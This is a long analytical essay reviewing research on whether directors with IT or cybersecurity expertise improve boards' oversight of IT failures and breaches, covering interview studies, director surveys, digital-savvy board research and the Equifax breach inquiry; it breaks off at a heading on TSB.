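An audit of financial controls covers only the systems that feed the accounts. The auditor checks who can alter the ledger and whether staff test changes to the accounting software. Limits on user access also help prevent data theft, but the auditor has no particular reason to look at a forgotten web server or the marketing department's customer database. Proudfoot and Madnick (Harvard Business Review, 2026) list mistaking regulatory compliance for security among the main reasons boards have become only slightly better at reducing cyber risk.

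*Linking Operational IT Failures to IT Control Weaknesses* (Benaroch and Chernobai, 2015) provides some evidence on how far the two kinds of control overlap. It matches descriptions of 212 IT failures at US financial companies between 1985 and 2011 to COBIT, a standard catalogue of 350 IT controls. In 86 of the failures, data leaked or reached unauthorized people. Of the 112 control weaknesses behind these, 57 were in systems security, and most of the others were in data management or the supervision of outside suppliers. Another 95 failures corrupted data or processing. Of the 165 weaknesses behind these, 93 were in acquiring and maintaining software or in installing and testing changes, and only nine were in systems security.

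The division is probably less clear in reality. One of the researchers and two MBA students assigned the weaknesses after reading what had gone wrong, and reading about stolen data would naturally lead them to choose a weakness in security. The sample also has no companies that had the same weaknesses but no failure. Even so, the controls that protect the accuracy of accounts look much more like the controls that were weak in the processing failures than those that were weak in the leaks.

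Ashraf and colleagues' finding is therefore some reason to expect fewer botched updates and processing errors at companies with an IT expert on the audit committee, and a weaker reason to expect fewer data thefts. Fewer malfunctions could still be valuable, since Goldstein and colleagues found that share prices fell after malfunctions but hardly moved after data incidents. Researchers could test this difference by following companies whose audit committees gain or lose an IT expert and counting the two kinds of failure separately.

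## What directors and security chiefs say in interviews and surveys

Audit findings can suggest that an expert director made a difference, but they can't show how. In *Inexpert Supervision* (Management Science, 2026), Lowry, Vance and Vance study this question through interviews with 20 company directors, 11 executives responsible for security and 7 consultants who advise boards. They found that directors with and without security expertise do much the same things, such as hearing the CISO's report and asking questions about it. They conclude that without expertise this oversight is mostly symbolic, following accepted practice without testing what management says.

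The researchers found participants by snowball sampling, in which early participants refer later ones. They counted five of the 20 directors as experts, based on the directors' own assessments and on whether they had been directly responsible for managing cybersecurity. At least two researchers took part in each interview, which lasted 50 minutes on average. All three researchers then coded every interview separately, labeling statements about themes such as directors' dealings with security executives, and compared their results. They stopped recruiting when participants told them nothing new. The first 27 of the 41 interviews had already produced every code they used.

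Separate coding makes it less likely that one researcher's reading shaped the results, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. People tend to recommend people they know, and a director who agrees to spend an hour discussing cybersecurity probably takes it more seriously than most directors do. A workshop version of *Inexpert Supervision* dates from 2021, so some of the interviews are about five years old, and boards may have learned a lot since then.

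### How oversight becomes symbolic

Directors without expertise often asked about security because of something they had read. Several CISOs got more questions after a breach at another company made the news, and some participants thought directors lost interest as the coverage died down. The questions were often general ("How are we doing?") or came from lists that bodies such as NACD distribute. One expert director said that CISOs and directors speak such different languages that a briefing can become a "dialogue of the deaf".

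Directors who cannot judge the answers turn to the CISO for help. Nearly all the CISOs gave their boards some training, which is reasonable. But some also told the board what a good security programme looks like, how advanced the company's programme should be, or which kind of audit to order. The board was then judging the CISO by standards the CISO had supplied, which Lowry, Vance and Vance call circular governance.

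Their most striking example is a CISO who gave the board a list of questions to ask. The *Inexpert Supervision* online appendix quotes a CISO on what seems to be the same episode, and this account is milder. The CISO took a published article on the ten questions boards should ask, wrote out the answers and sent them to the directors in advance. The CISO didn't choose the questions, but directors who already have written answers have less reason to press for better ones.

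A board that relies on the CISO this heavily will have trouble noticing when a report leaves something out. One CISO recalled that a former CIO's instructions for board presentations were to "paint your performance in the best possible light". The next CIO refused to show the board figures that reflected badly on the company's security spending. In both cases the CIO wanted the report to look better, so a private meeting between the board and the CISO might have helped as much as an expert director.

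To find out how common such filtering is, the researchers surveyed another 33 CISOs. Their median estimate was that 40 percent of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. This is weak evidence because only 2 percent of the people invited replied, and they were giving their impressions of other companies. The researchers asked about other companies because people tend to hide their own misconduct, but people may also exaggerate the misconduct of others.

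Some directors doubted that a CISO had much to gain from filtering information for the board. One said that a bad audit finding can help a CISO get a bigger budget. If so, CISOs have a reason to exaggerate risks as well as to hide failures, and a board without expertise would struggle to recognise either.

Directors without expertise mostly thought their oversight was good enough, so they saw little need to change it. One said, "We ask the right questions, we get the right people in front of us." Another, who was also the company's finance chief, had invited the CISO to join the interview. The director could not see how an expert on the board would improve oversight, but the CISO thought it would make oversight deeper and more structured.

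Earlier researchers usually explained symbolic oversight as a show for outsiders or as the result of powerful managers. Lowry, Vance and Vance believe the directors they met were sincere, and point out that CISOs are not powerful executives. If they are right, the threat of lawsuits would do little to improve oversight, because directors who think they are already doing the job well would not know what to change.

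### What expert directors did differently

In the best-documented case, a sitting CIO on another company's board asked for an independent review of that company's security. When the other directors asked what the problem was, the CIO replied that nobody could know without a review. The company's CISO confirmed this account to the researchers, saying that without this director the company would not have commissioned the review and might never have adopted a scale for measuring how well developed its security was.

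At another company, a director without expertise made a similar effort, meeting the CIO and CISO every two months to go through security issues in detail. The director found the subject overwhelming. The CIO regarded the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director, with no immediate benefit to security.

*Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments* found that breaches were rarer with an outside CIO, and the first case shows one way an outside CIO could reduce them. But nobody measured whether the review prevented any breaches. One CISO also observed that expert directors can become too involved and take up the security team's time.

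### Who thinks expertise matters

Lowry, Vance and Vance counted how many people in each group held three of the opinions most important to their argument. The totals differ because not everyone gave a view on every question.

| Opinion | Directors without expertise | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise substantially affects directors' questions | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
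| Filtering by CISOs is a concern | 4 of 12, or 5 of 13 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Effective oversight needs expertise | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

The second row gives two figures for directors without expertise because the published counts add up to 12 people, while the percentages beside them fit 13. This matters slightly because the paper states that most of these directors thought filtering unlikely. That is true if the number was seven of 12, as the counts show, but not if it was six of 13, as the percentages imply.

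Expert directors have an interest in saying that boards need experts, and other directors have an interest in saying they don't. The researchers concede that this bias is likely. They interviewed executives and consultants partly as a check on it, but these groups have their own interests. One consultant said that an expert on the board gives the CISO someone to talk to and brings security more money and attention. Some CISOs may also hope for a board seat.

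Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. A third of the directors without expertise said that effective oversight requires expertise. Another director without expertise, who took a middle position on that question, called an expert colleague's suggestions "a godsend". The CISO who credited a director with the independent review was also admitting that the security team had not arranged one on its own.

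Interviews like these are good evidence of how oversight works, including who asks for a review and who decides what the board sees. They can't show whether breaches become rarer, which the study did not try to measure. Nor can they show that oversight is merely symbolic, because that is also a claim about results, and questions that an expert finds superficial may be enough if the CISO is good. The other directors' confidence doesn't resolve this, because they would be confident whether or not they were overlooking a problem.

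The article mostly says that oversight by boards without expertise "may" lack substance. In *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same researchers write that when boards lack expertise, "their oversight is ineffective". The interviews do not support this stronger claim.

### Choosing a good security chief instead

Proudfoot and Madnick used the same kind of evidence to recommend that boards concentrate on choosing and overseeing strong security executives instead of recruiting experts. They say directors judging those executives should consider whether security briefings are clear and relevant, whether the company is preparing to keep operating through an attack, and whether the board discusses security regularly or only after alarming news.

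Their figure of more than 75 interviews probably combines the research for two longer papers. *The Importance of Board Member Actions for Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management* (Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues, 2023) used 35 interviews, and *Recommendations for Advancing Cybersecurity Governance in the Boardroom* (Proudfoot, Cram and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 42 people. The first 22 interviews for the 2023 paper were with security executives and practitioners and dealt mainly with regulation. The team became interested in boards when half of these people stressed the importance of executives and boards working well together. The participants were volunteers from an international cybersecurity forum, so this sample, like the other, probably leans towards people who care about the subject.

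The advice depends on directors being able to tell which security executives are strong, and some of the best evidence that they may struggle to do so comes from the team's earlier work. Proudfoot and colleagues warned in 2023 that a marginally qualified CISO who seems credible can make a board complacent, while an excellent one who explains things badly can seem incompetent. A media-industry director told them that when the presenter comes across as credible, the board "is kind of done with the issue". Directors are now supposed to judge the clarity of briefings, but a weak CISO who is persuasive would do well on that measure.

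An expert director could help with that judgement, but Proudfoot and Madnick argue that expertise goes out of date quickly. Some directors in *Inexpert Supervision* agreed, and one thought that someone who was an expert five years ago might not be much of one today.

How well this answer works depends on the expert's role. Knowledge of particular attacks and products goes out of date, but the habit of asking for measurements, or for proof that the company has tested its backups, should last much longer. An expert whose knowledge is three years old may also still know far more than the other directors, who would otherwise have to judge the CISO themselves.

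A case in the *Inexpert Supervision* appendix shows how the two positions overlap. An expert director questioned a CISO and concluded that the CISO's knowledge was out of date, because the CISO concentrated on keeping intruders out instead of assuming that some would get in. The company replaced the CISO. This is what Proudfoot and Madnick want boards to do, but the director doubted that the board would have done it without an expert. However, the only account of the episode is the director's.

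The team is now more sceptical of expert directors than in 2023, when Proudfoot and colleagues called it "critical" to have at least one person with cyber knowledge on the board. Their interviewees at the time disagreed about how much technical knowledge directors should have, and some worried about directors who become absorbed in detail. One board member called technology questions "seductive" because they have answers, whereas it is much harder to judge whether a company has the right strategy. Experts may be especially prone to becoming absorbed in such questions, which is a better argument for the team's present view than how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

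Researchers could test whether technology-expert directors are better judges of security executives without waiting for breaches. They could show each director a recorded briefing in which the CISO conceals a known failure, and count how many ask about it. If 60 percent of experts and 30 percent of other directors asked, a study with about 42 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, whereas studies of breach rates need thousands of firm-years. The experts could include former CISOs who left the job one, five and ten years ago, which would also show how quickly expertise becomes outdated.

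### How directors rate themselves

NACD's *Data Pack* (2025) reports a survey of public company directors. Seventy-three percent of 160 respondents agreed that their own understanding of cybersecurity was strong enough for effective oversight, and 75 percent said the same of their board as a whole. Only 27 percent of 158 respondents thought their board would benefit from recruiting a director with cybersecurity expertise, while 37 percent disagreed and 35 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

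These answers fit the claim that directors without expertise consider their own oversight sufficient, but they also have a simpler explanation. In NACD's earlier survey, more than three-quarters of directors said their board already had a cybersecurity expert, and a director who believes that has little reason to want another, whether or not expertise is useful. Comparing directors who have worked in security with those who have not would be more informative than the overall percentages, but the published figures do not separate the two groups.

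The respondents may also be better informed than most directors, because the survey drew on NACD's own members, who have access to its courses and briefings (NACD, 2025). Even so, 34 percent of public company directors and 45 percent of private company directors considered it very or extremely important for their board to improve its cybersecurity expertise, according to *Principle Three* (2026), a chapter of NACD's handbook. People can hold both views if they think training will be enough.

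Other surveys suggest less confidence. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 330 non-executive directors in four regions and found that only 10 percent were strongly confident in the value of their company's cybersecurity investments. This question differs from NACD's, since a director can understand the risks without being sure that the money is well spent. But the board approves the budget, and directors need to know what it buys in order to oversee it. Lowry, Vance and Vance also cite a survey in which 577 US public company directors rated their boards' effectiveness in 19 areas of responsibility and gave cybersecurity the lowest rating.

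People who report to boards seem to rate them less highly than directors do. *Boards Need a More Active Approach to Cybersecurity* (Barsky and Pearlson, 2025) describes a survey in which many executives considered their company's cybersecurity funding adequate, but only a minority saw their board as proactive or innovative on cyber threats. These answers do not directly conflict with the directors' answers, because a board can understand the subject and still be passive. To find out whether directors overrate themselves, NACD could ask the CISO at each respondent's company the same questions about the board and compare the answers.

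### When colleagues defer to the expert

NACD's *Why Boards Need Collective Cybersecurity Literacy*, an opinion article by two employees of Rubrik, a security company that helps fund NACD, describes how an expert can weaken a board. Management gives a briefing, the other directors look to the expert instead of examining what they have heard, the expert nods, and the board moves on. The writers call this a "silo of one" and argue that US law does not allow directors to delegate their duty of oversight to one colleague. The article offers no data on how often boards defer to an expert like this.

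A security executive in the *Inexpert Supervision* appendix described nearly the same behaviour as an advantage. The executive said that when the CISO leaves the room, the other directors can look to the expert and ask, "thumbs up?" This shows that people close to boards expect deference. Whether deference does harm depends on what the other directors would have contributed. One director without expertise said that everyone on the board still asked questions and didn't rely on the expert to come up with them.

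Suppose nine directors without expertise each have an independent 5 percent chance of spotting a misleading report. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 37 percent. If an expert who would spot it half the time joins and the other nine stop paying attention, the board's chance rises to 50 percent. This complete deference would leave the board worse off only if each of the nine had more than about a 7 percent chance on their own. Directors with similar careers tend to miss the same things, so the nine would probably do worse together than this calculation suggests.

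An expert can judge whether a recovery plan is technically sound, but the whole board has to decide how long the company can be offline and how much loss it will accept. A former retail executive may understand better than a former CISO what a week without online orders would cost in December. If the other directors treat the expert's approval of the plan as an answer to those questions too, their own knowledge goes unused.

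Directors on boards without an expert also defer, but to the CISO, who runs the programme under review. An expert director is more independent of the programme, though less so if the expert helped to choose the CISO or has worked with the CISO before, as may often happen in a small profession.

The other directors may also do the opposite and ignore the expert. Proudfoot and colleagues warn that directors with other priorities can overpower a lone cybersecurity expert, and they recommend basic training for the whole board partly for this reason. Training would help with both problems, since directors who understand the vocabulary can follow an expert's argument and question it. Following an argument takes less knowledge than making one, so short courses could still help even though several experts in *Inexpert Supervision* doubted that they could replace a career in security.

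A board could also recruit a second expert to challenge the first. Research on banks suggests, though, that a board can have too many specialists. Almandoz and Tilcsik argue in *When experts become liabilities* that having a higher proportion of directors from banking makes a bank more likely to fail when decisions are very uncertain. They used data on more than 1,300 US community banks over 17 years, according to IESE Business School (2016), which describes the danger as boards dominated by bankers. Two security experts on a board of ten would be far from dominating it.

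## Technology-expert directors and digital transformation

Researchers at MIT CISR think two technology experts on a board are too few to make a difference, but their research is about profits and growth, not breaches. Companies may recruit technology experts both to make their systems safer and to help with digital transformation, the reorganisation of products and operations around digital technology. These aims can conflict, because a company that adopts technology faster has more new systems that can fail.

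### Three digitally savvy directors

MIT Sloan Management Review's *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), by Peter Weill, Stephanie Woerner and two company directors, defines digital savvy as an understanding of how emerging technologies will affect business success over the next decade. The researchers searched the biographies of 40,000 directors for words that suggest exposure to digital work, since biographies don't show understanding directly. Woerner reports in *Digitally Savvy Boards* (2025) that the search used 275 keywords and phrases. A marketing executive who had launched a retailer's app might well qualify as digitally savvy without knowing enough to question a security report.

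According to Relihan's *The one thing missing from your board of directors*, 295 of 1,233 companies with revenue above $1 billion had at least three such directors. Compared with the others, these companies had 38 percent higher revenue growth, 17 percent higher profit margins, 34 percent higher return on assets and 34 percent higher growth in market value. These are relative differences, so if the other companies' revenue grew by 5 percent a year, revenue at these companies would have grown by 6.9 percent, not 43 percent.

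Companies with only one or two savvy directors did little better than those with none, according to an MIT Sloan press release (2019). Woerner quotes a board chair who had seen the same thing. The chair said that the first savvy director changed little and that two "talked mostly to each other", but with three, digital matters came up in every conversation.

### Software companies and newspapers

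Technology companies often grow fast, and they fill their boards with people from the technology business. Woerner and NACD both say the MIT comparison was between companies in the same industry, which should remove the difference between a typical software company and a typical steelmaker. Other differences may remain, depending on how narrowly the researchers defined an industry. A broad definition could group newspapers and broadcasters with software companies.

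In this invented sector of 100 companies, a savvy board has no effect on growth:

| | Companies | With a savvy board | Revenue growth, with or without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 30 | 20 | 8% |
| Newspapers and broadcasters | 70 | 14 | 4% |

The 34 companies with savvy boards grow by 6.4 percent on average and the other 66 by 4.6 percent. This relative gap of 38 percent matches the one in the MIT study, but it exists only because most of the savvy boards belong to software companies. A threshold of three technology directors could arise in the same way, because software companies tend to have several directors from the technology business, while a newspaper with one or two would still grow at the rate typical of newspapers.

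Relihan's main example, the doughnut and ice-cream company Dunkin' Brands, shows how hard it is to credit a board for a company's results. Dunkin' Brands had a savvy board and launched a payment app in 2012. In 2016 almost $500 million of sales came through mobile devices, and the company's net profit margin was 22.9 percent, against 9.7 percent for its industry. But Dunkin' Brands was mainly a franchisor. It collected fees from shop owners, who paid for the staff and the coffee, and such companies tend to have high margins even without an app.

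A fast-growing company finds it easier to recruit technology executives to its board, so the growth may come before the appointments. A better test would follow companies as they gained their third savvy director and check whether growth was already rising.

### New keywords after the old ones stopped working

The MIT team repeated the analysis in 2024 with the same keywords. They classed 72 percent of boards as digitally savvy and found no statistically significant link with financial performance. They then made a new list of 162 words, built from 31 base words, that gave more weight to AI and other recent technologies. By this measure, 26 percent of the boards of 2,788 companies had three or more savvy directors. Weill, Woerner and Banner report in *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance* that return on equity at companies with such boards was 10.9 percentage points above the industry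 average, while at companies without them it was 3.8 points below.

Those two figures are the same finding, because if 26 percent of companies are 10.9 points above average, the other 74 percent must be about 3.8 points below it.

Woerner explains the change by saying that the older digital skills had become standard and no longer set a company apart. That may be right, but the keywords may also just pick out companies close to whichever technology is booming, such as mobile and cloud services in the 2010s and AI in the early 2020s. The team chose the new list after the old one had stopped predicting performance, and a theory is hard to refute if researchers can change its keywords whenever the link disappears. They could now test it by keeping the 2024 list fixed and checking whether the same 26 percent of companies do better from 2025 onwards.

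Timing is also a problem, because the biographies and the performance data both cover the period from the start of 2021 to early 2024. A company that made money from AI in 2022 had good reason to mention AI in its directors' biographies in 2023. Changes in wording probably also explain part of the rise from 24 to 72 percent, since boards replace their members slowly. Some of the companies also differ between the two samples, since the second is more than twice the size of the first with the same revenue threshold.

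A few very large companies may account for much of the gap. On average, companies with AI-savvy boards were worth $15.5 billion more than their industry average, and the rest were worth $5.4 billion less. Since about 725 companies had such a board, a single company worth $2 trillion could raise that group's average by as much as $2.8 billion, and several US technology companies were worth about that much or more in early 2024. Return on equity has a similar weakness, because it divides profit by equity, and a company that has bought back most of its shares can have very little equity left. Medians would show whether the typical company with an AI-savvy board does better.

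### Directors who rate their own companies

Researchers can use surveys to learn what boards do about technology, which biographies don't show. Turel and Bart (2014) used answers from 171 board members in *Board-level IT governance and organizational performance*. Boards governed IT more closely when the organisation needed fast, reliable systems or innovative ones, the same two needs that Nolan and McFarlan used to sort companies. But closer governance was associated with better performance whatever the organisation needed. Turel and Bart suggest that boards that match their oversight to current needs may miss new ways of using IT. If so, Nolan and McFarlan were wrong to think that companies with modest needs can leave IT oversight to the audit committee.

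The weakness is that the same person rated both the board and the company. A director who is proud of the company will tend to give high marks to both. If governance and performance were unrelated, but 20 percent of the variation in each rating came from how the director feels about the company in general, the two ratings would still have a correlation of 0.20. With 171 respondents, any correlation above 0.15 is statistically significant at the usual level.

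Turel and Bart cite a standard method of adjusting for this bias, but any adjustment has to assume how the bias works. Measuring performance from audited accounts would avoid the bias. Turel, Liu and Bart (2019), in *Is board IT governance a silver bullet?*, got a similar result from a survey of 89 directors, who could be biased in the same way. Both surveys cover what boards do rather than who sits on them.

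*Board IT competence and firm performance*, by Joshi, van Peteghem and colleagues, used a much larger sample, 32,856 firm-years from 2000 to 2018. Companies with more IT competence on the board performed better, and their performance varied less from year to year. The second finding is more relevant here because serious IT failures should make results less steady. But many other things do too, and the association alone can't show whether the boards' competence made performance steadier or the companies were already stable.

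### Digital words in annual reports

Few companies publish figures on the extent of their digital transformation, so researchers, especially those studying China, often count digital terms in annual reports. For example, in *Can executives' digital background develop the level of AI utilization in enterprises*, Yu et al. (2025) started with the term "artificial intelligence" and used Word2vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, to find related ones. They kept 73 terms, including "deep learning" and "smart insurance", but also "cloud computing" and "wearable products". They then measured how much AI a company uses by counting how many times these terms appear in its report.

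They then compared the counts with the number of senior managers who had digital degrees or jobs, leaving out directors. The main regression covers 27,009 firm-years between 2012 and 2022 and gives each company its own baseline:

ln(AI terms + 1) = company baseline + year effect + 0.103 × ln(digital managers + 1) + controls + error

Going from no digital managers to one corresponds to about 7 percent more AI terms in a company's report (0.103 × ln 2 ≈ 0.071), or one or two more in a report with 20. The extra terms may reflect a new AI system, or the new manager may only have reworded part of the report.

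A technical director could have the same effect on the wording. Fixed effects don't solve this problem, because the vocabulary changes when the director arrives. Companies also have a reason to sound digital. Filatotchev, Lanzolla and Syrigos (2023), in *Impact of CEO's Digital Technology Orientation and Board Characteristics on Firm Value*, argue that investors value a company more highly when its chief executive is more oriented towards digital technology than its peers' chief executives, and that directors with digital expertise strengthen this effect. If they are right, companies with expert directors gain the most from talking about technology.

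Yu et al. tried to address reverse causation by using the previous year's number of digital managers as an instrument. But a company whose owners are enthusiastic about AI will probably have digital managers and write about AI in both years, so the instrument has the same problem. With the instrument, the coefficient also rises more than fivefold, from 0.103 to 0.561, though Yu et al. see no substantial difference between the two results.

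Counts of digital terms in company reports seem to reflect something outside the reports. *Corporate digital transformation and rank and file employee satisfaction* links more digital language in Chinese companies' reports to better reviews from their employees on a jobs website. The researchers warn that differences in disclosure may affect their measure. Growing companies may also have both happier staff and more to say about technology.

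### Patents and IT budgets

*Executives' IT background and corporate digital technology innovation* (Cao and Wu, 2025) finds that Chinese listed companies filed more digital patent applications when a larger share of their board members and senior managers had studied or worked in IT. The study covers 22,227 firm-years from 2011 to 2021, in which that share averaged 9.4 percent. The coefficient on the share is 0.822, with the logarithm of one plus the number of applications as the outcome. An increase of one standard deviation, or 14.6 percentage points, therefore corresponds to an increase of about 13 percent in one plus the number of applications. A company that files two applications a year would file about 2.4.

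Two details are fairly encouraging. The association was three times as strong for invention patents as for utility models, which Chinese examiners grant after a much lighter check. If companies were just padding their patent counts, the opposite would probably be true. The association was also stronger outside the information industry than within it, so software companies alone can't explain it.

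However, Cao and Wu's model has baselines for industries, years and provinces, not for individual companies. So it may compare a maker of industrial robots with a maker of hand tools, and the robot maker will have both more engineers in senior posts and more digital patents. Their correction for selection uses the number of local universities that are strong in computer science or software engineering. Those universities also train the engineers who write the patents, so they can affect patenting independently of the board.

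The published figures for this instrument are also inconsistent. The table marks the coefficient as significant at the 1 percent level, but the coefficient is 0.007 and the standard error is 0.079, which would be far from significant, so at least one of these entries must be wrong. If universities are counted by province, the province baselines would completely absorb the count, because it comes from a single evaluation in 2017.

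In Cao and Wu's results, less short-sighted management accounts for less than 1 percent of the total association between executives' IT backgrounds and patents, although they believe it is part of how these executives help. Multiplying the effect of IT backgrounds on short-sightedness by the effect of short-sightedness on patents gives 0.006 (−0.055 × −0.118). Attention to digital technology accounts for about a third of the association (1.934 × 0.134 = 0.26). They measure attention by counting digital words in management's section of the annual report, so this result is also some evidence that companies that write more about technology produce more of it.

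Because Cao and Wu combine directors with managers, their result doesn't show what directors alone contribute. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Experts on the board*, look only at directors, in Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2022. They find more digital innovation at companies with IT-savvy directors, and suggest that these directors encourage longer-term thinking and collaboration with universities. *Board digital expertise and digital innovation* (2025) reports a similar association, using an innovation index for 296 Chinese commercial banks (2,227 bank-years from 2008 to 2018). Comparing banks only with other banks removes most of the technology-company problem. Both abstracts give the direction of the effect but not its size.

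The type of expertise may matter more than the amount. The Executive Magazine's *The Hidden Influence Behind Digital Transformation* describes research on outside directors and concludes that companies gain more from flexible thinking than from deep technical knowledge of outdated systems. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy, a management professor, says in the article that outside directors "can either promote or hinder transformation". If a study groups a retired mainframe manager with a cloud engineer, the two effects could easily cancel out in its average.

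Spending is another outcome that a company can't change by rewriting its report. *Three Essays on IT Leadership*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, uses an instrumental variable to estimate that tech-savvy directors raise IT investment from 1.6 to 4 percent of revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is an extra $240 million a year, which seems a lot for the board to add, so the instrument may be weak or invalid. The thesis also finds that companies with such directors were 34 percent more likely to appear in the InformationWeek 500, a ranking of companies by their use of IT. It attributes most of the effect to directors getting managers to pay more attention to IT.

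Neither patents nor budgets show whether a project worked. Nobody seems to have compared directors' backgrounds with the shares of IT projects that companies finished on time, finished late and abandoned. These shares would be the most useful measure of transformation for judging technical failures, since a botched migration counts as both a failed project and an outage.

### Faster adoption and more ways to fail

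If expert directors do speed up the adoption of technology, the number of failures depends on two things:

failures = number of systems × failures per system

Suppose IT spending rises from 1.6 to 4 percent of revenue, as in the thesis, and the number of systems rises in proportion. Each system would then have to fail 60 percent less often to keep the total number of failures the same. With a more believable increase of 20 percent, the failure rate would have to fall by 17 percent. So a director could make every system safer and the company could still have more failures. But a company can also spend the money on replacing a 20-year-old system or testing its backups, which should make failures rarer.

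The MIT research gives some reason to worry about how the money is spent. According to MIT Sloan, digitally savvy directors tend to look at the risk of not doing something new rather than the risk of the project itself. Directors the team interviewed advised boards to discuss why rather than how, because discussing how takes too much time. One said the company's technology and innovation committee spends 80 percent of its meetings on strategic issues. This may be good advice for growth, but outages usually come from how a company carries out a project. However, Woerner found that AI-savvy boards were more likely than others to have a committee that deals with cybersecurity.

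No study appears to have measured both adoption and failures for the same expert directors. Wang, Ngai and colleagues come close. They found that innovative companies had more breaches, but that the link was weaker where managers had IT expertise. This suggests that expertise offsets some of the added risk, but it doesn't show how much of the innovation was due to the experts.

The Hong Kong thesis covers both subjects, but in separate essays about different people. Its second essay finds that companies were less likely to have serious weaknesses in their IT controls when their CIOs had more connections outside the company, particularly with other companies' directors. Connections inside the company had no such benefit. The essay attributes the benefit of outside connections to CIOs learning from failures elsewhere, which fits the finding that a company gained more from appointing an outside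 CIO whose own company had suffered a breach.

Connections between boards may sharpen the conflict. Zhang and Chen found that IT-savvy directors did more for innovation when they were at the centre of the network of directors. Hsu and Wang found more security incidents at US companies with boards in that position. The two studies cover different countries, and big companies are central in both, so the results may be unrelated. A researcher with data on patents, directors and breaches at the same companies could check whether they are related.

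A researcher estimating how technology-expert directors affect cyber and IT failures would have to decide whether to control for IT spending. A model with that control compares companies with equal IT budgets, so it leaves out any failures that experts cause by persuading the company to buy more technology. That is the right comparison for a board that has already fixed its IT budget and wants a director to oversee it. Shareholders voting on a new director need the estimate without the control, because the director may help to set the budget.

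## What official inquiries found about boards after major failures

Official inquiries can sometimes show what directors knew and asked before a failure, because investigators read internal documents and question the people involved. Studies of breach rates and share prices can't show this. Investigators have examined the theft of data from the US credit bureau Equifax in 2017, a failed computer migration at the British bank TSB in 2018, and a 2025 outage at the Australian phone company Optus that cut off emergency calls.

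### Equifax's technology committee

*Data Breach at Equifax* (Srinivasan, Pitcher and Goldberg, 2017), a Harvard case study based on published sources, traces how hackers entered Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. A patch came out on 6 March 2017. The US government alerted Equifax on 8 March, and the next day the company's security staff forwarded the warning to about 430 employees. Company policy gave them 48 hours to install the patch, but nobody installed it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, and two scans for vulnerable software missed that site. Hackers found the site on 10 March and began collecting personal data on 13 May. Equifax noticed on 29 July, when staff renewed an expired security certificate, which switched a traffic monitor back on. By then the hackers had data on more than 145 million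 Americans.

Equifax's board already had much of what supporters of technology-expert directors recommend. The company's March 2017 *Proxy Statement* lists a five-member technology committee. Its chair, John McKinley, had been chief technology officer at News Corporation, AOL and Merrill Lynch. Another member, Mark Templeton, had run the software company Citrix for 16 years. Both had been on the board since 2008. McKinley would fall into the second tier of NightDragon and Diligent's scheme, so whether Equifax had an expert depends on the definition. None of the directors' biographies mentions a career in security.

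The committee met four times in 2016. Its duties were mostly about technology strategy and investment. They included "technology risk", but security appeared only as the last in a list of topics on which the committee gave guidance. The audit committee reviewed IT controls and the company's policies on risk. McKinley, the technology expert, sat on both committees and so could take part in the work of each. Proxy statements list committees' duties but not their discussions, so they don't record what, if anything, McKinley asked about patching.

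Congress looked mainly at management. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), its Republican staff reviewed 122,000 pages of documents, held transcribed interviews with three former employees who had worked directly on IT, and called the breach "entirely preventable". Interviews with IT employees are better evidence about a missed patch than about what the board did. Democratic staff published their own recommendations, which Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* describes as legislative reforms, such as requiring federal contractors to follow existing security standards.

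The company's structure made it easy to miss a patch. Security staff decided what needed patching, but only IT staff could install patches. The two groups reported to different executives, and the one responsible for security was the chief legal officer, who had no background in IT or security.

A special committee of independent directors investigated the breach, and on its recommendation the board gave the technology committee explicit responsibility for cybersecurity, according to Equifax's *Proxy Statement* (2018). The technology committee would get regular reports from the CISO, partly without other managers present, and hire an independent security expert. The board also appointed Scott McGregor, a former chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom with experience in cybersecurity. McKinley stayed on as chair of the technology committee. The directors apparently thought the committee's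 duties and information had been a bigger problem than its chair's competence, but they were judging their own colleagues. The board changed the membership of the audit and technology committees after the 2018 shareholder vote, according to Equifax's *DEF 14A* (2019).

### When an expert could have stopped the Equifax breach

A committee that meets four times a year has little chance of catching a single missed patch. If the Equifax committee's meetings were evenly spaced, there was about a 4 percent chance that one fell in the four days between the Struts patch and the hackers' arrival, and a 75 percent chance that one fell in the 68 days before they started collecting data. But a director who asked at that meeting whether Equifax had dealt with the Struts flaw would probably have been told in good faith that it had, because the scans had found nothing.

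A trained director might then have asked how the company decided where to scan, and whether it had a complete list of systems that used Struts. Those questions could have exposed the mistake. Installing the patch would no longer have been enough, though, because the hackers were already inside and went on to create more than 30 back doors.

The better opportunity came in 2016, when the accounting firm Deloitte audited Equifax's security. A former employee said the audit had found "a careless approach to patching systems". A technology committee that saw the audit could have demanded an inventory of systems and a quarterly count of overdue patches, and the company would have had months to act on the answers. But the findings may not have reached the committee, since another former employee recalled that it was hard to make even management understand what staff were asking for.

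Some of the warnings about Equifax needed no technical training to understand. Bitsight gave the company a D for software patching and an F for application security. In April 2017 the investment research firm MSCI gave it a zero for privacy and data security, while some similar companies scored as high as 9.5 out of 10. Any director could have asked management to explain the F, though an expert would have been better able to judge whether the explanation made sense.

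An expert director could not have saved the data once Equifax had found the intruders, because staff took the website offline on 30 July. The chief executive, Richard Smith, learned on 15 August that the hackers had stolen personal data. Smith also chaired the board, but he did not tell the lead director until 22 August, and the other directors heard on 24 and 25 August. If an expert director had heard three weeks earlier, they might have improved the company's much-criticised public response, which began on 7 September. Equifax has since separated the roles of chair and chief executive and changed its procedures so that news of an incident travels faster.

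### TSB's untested second data centre

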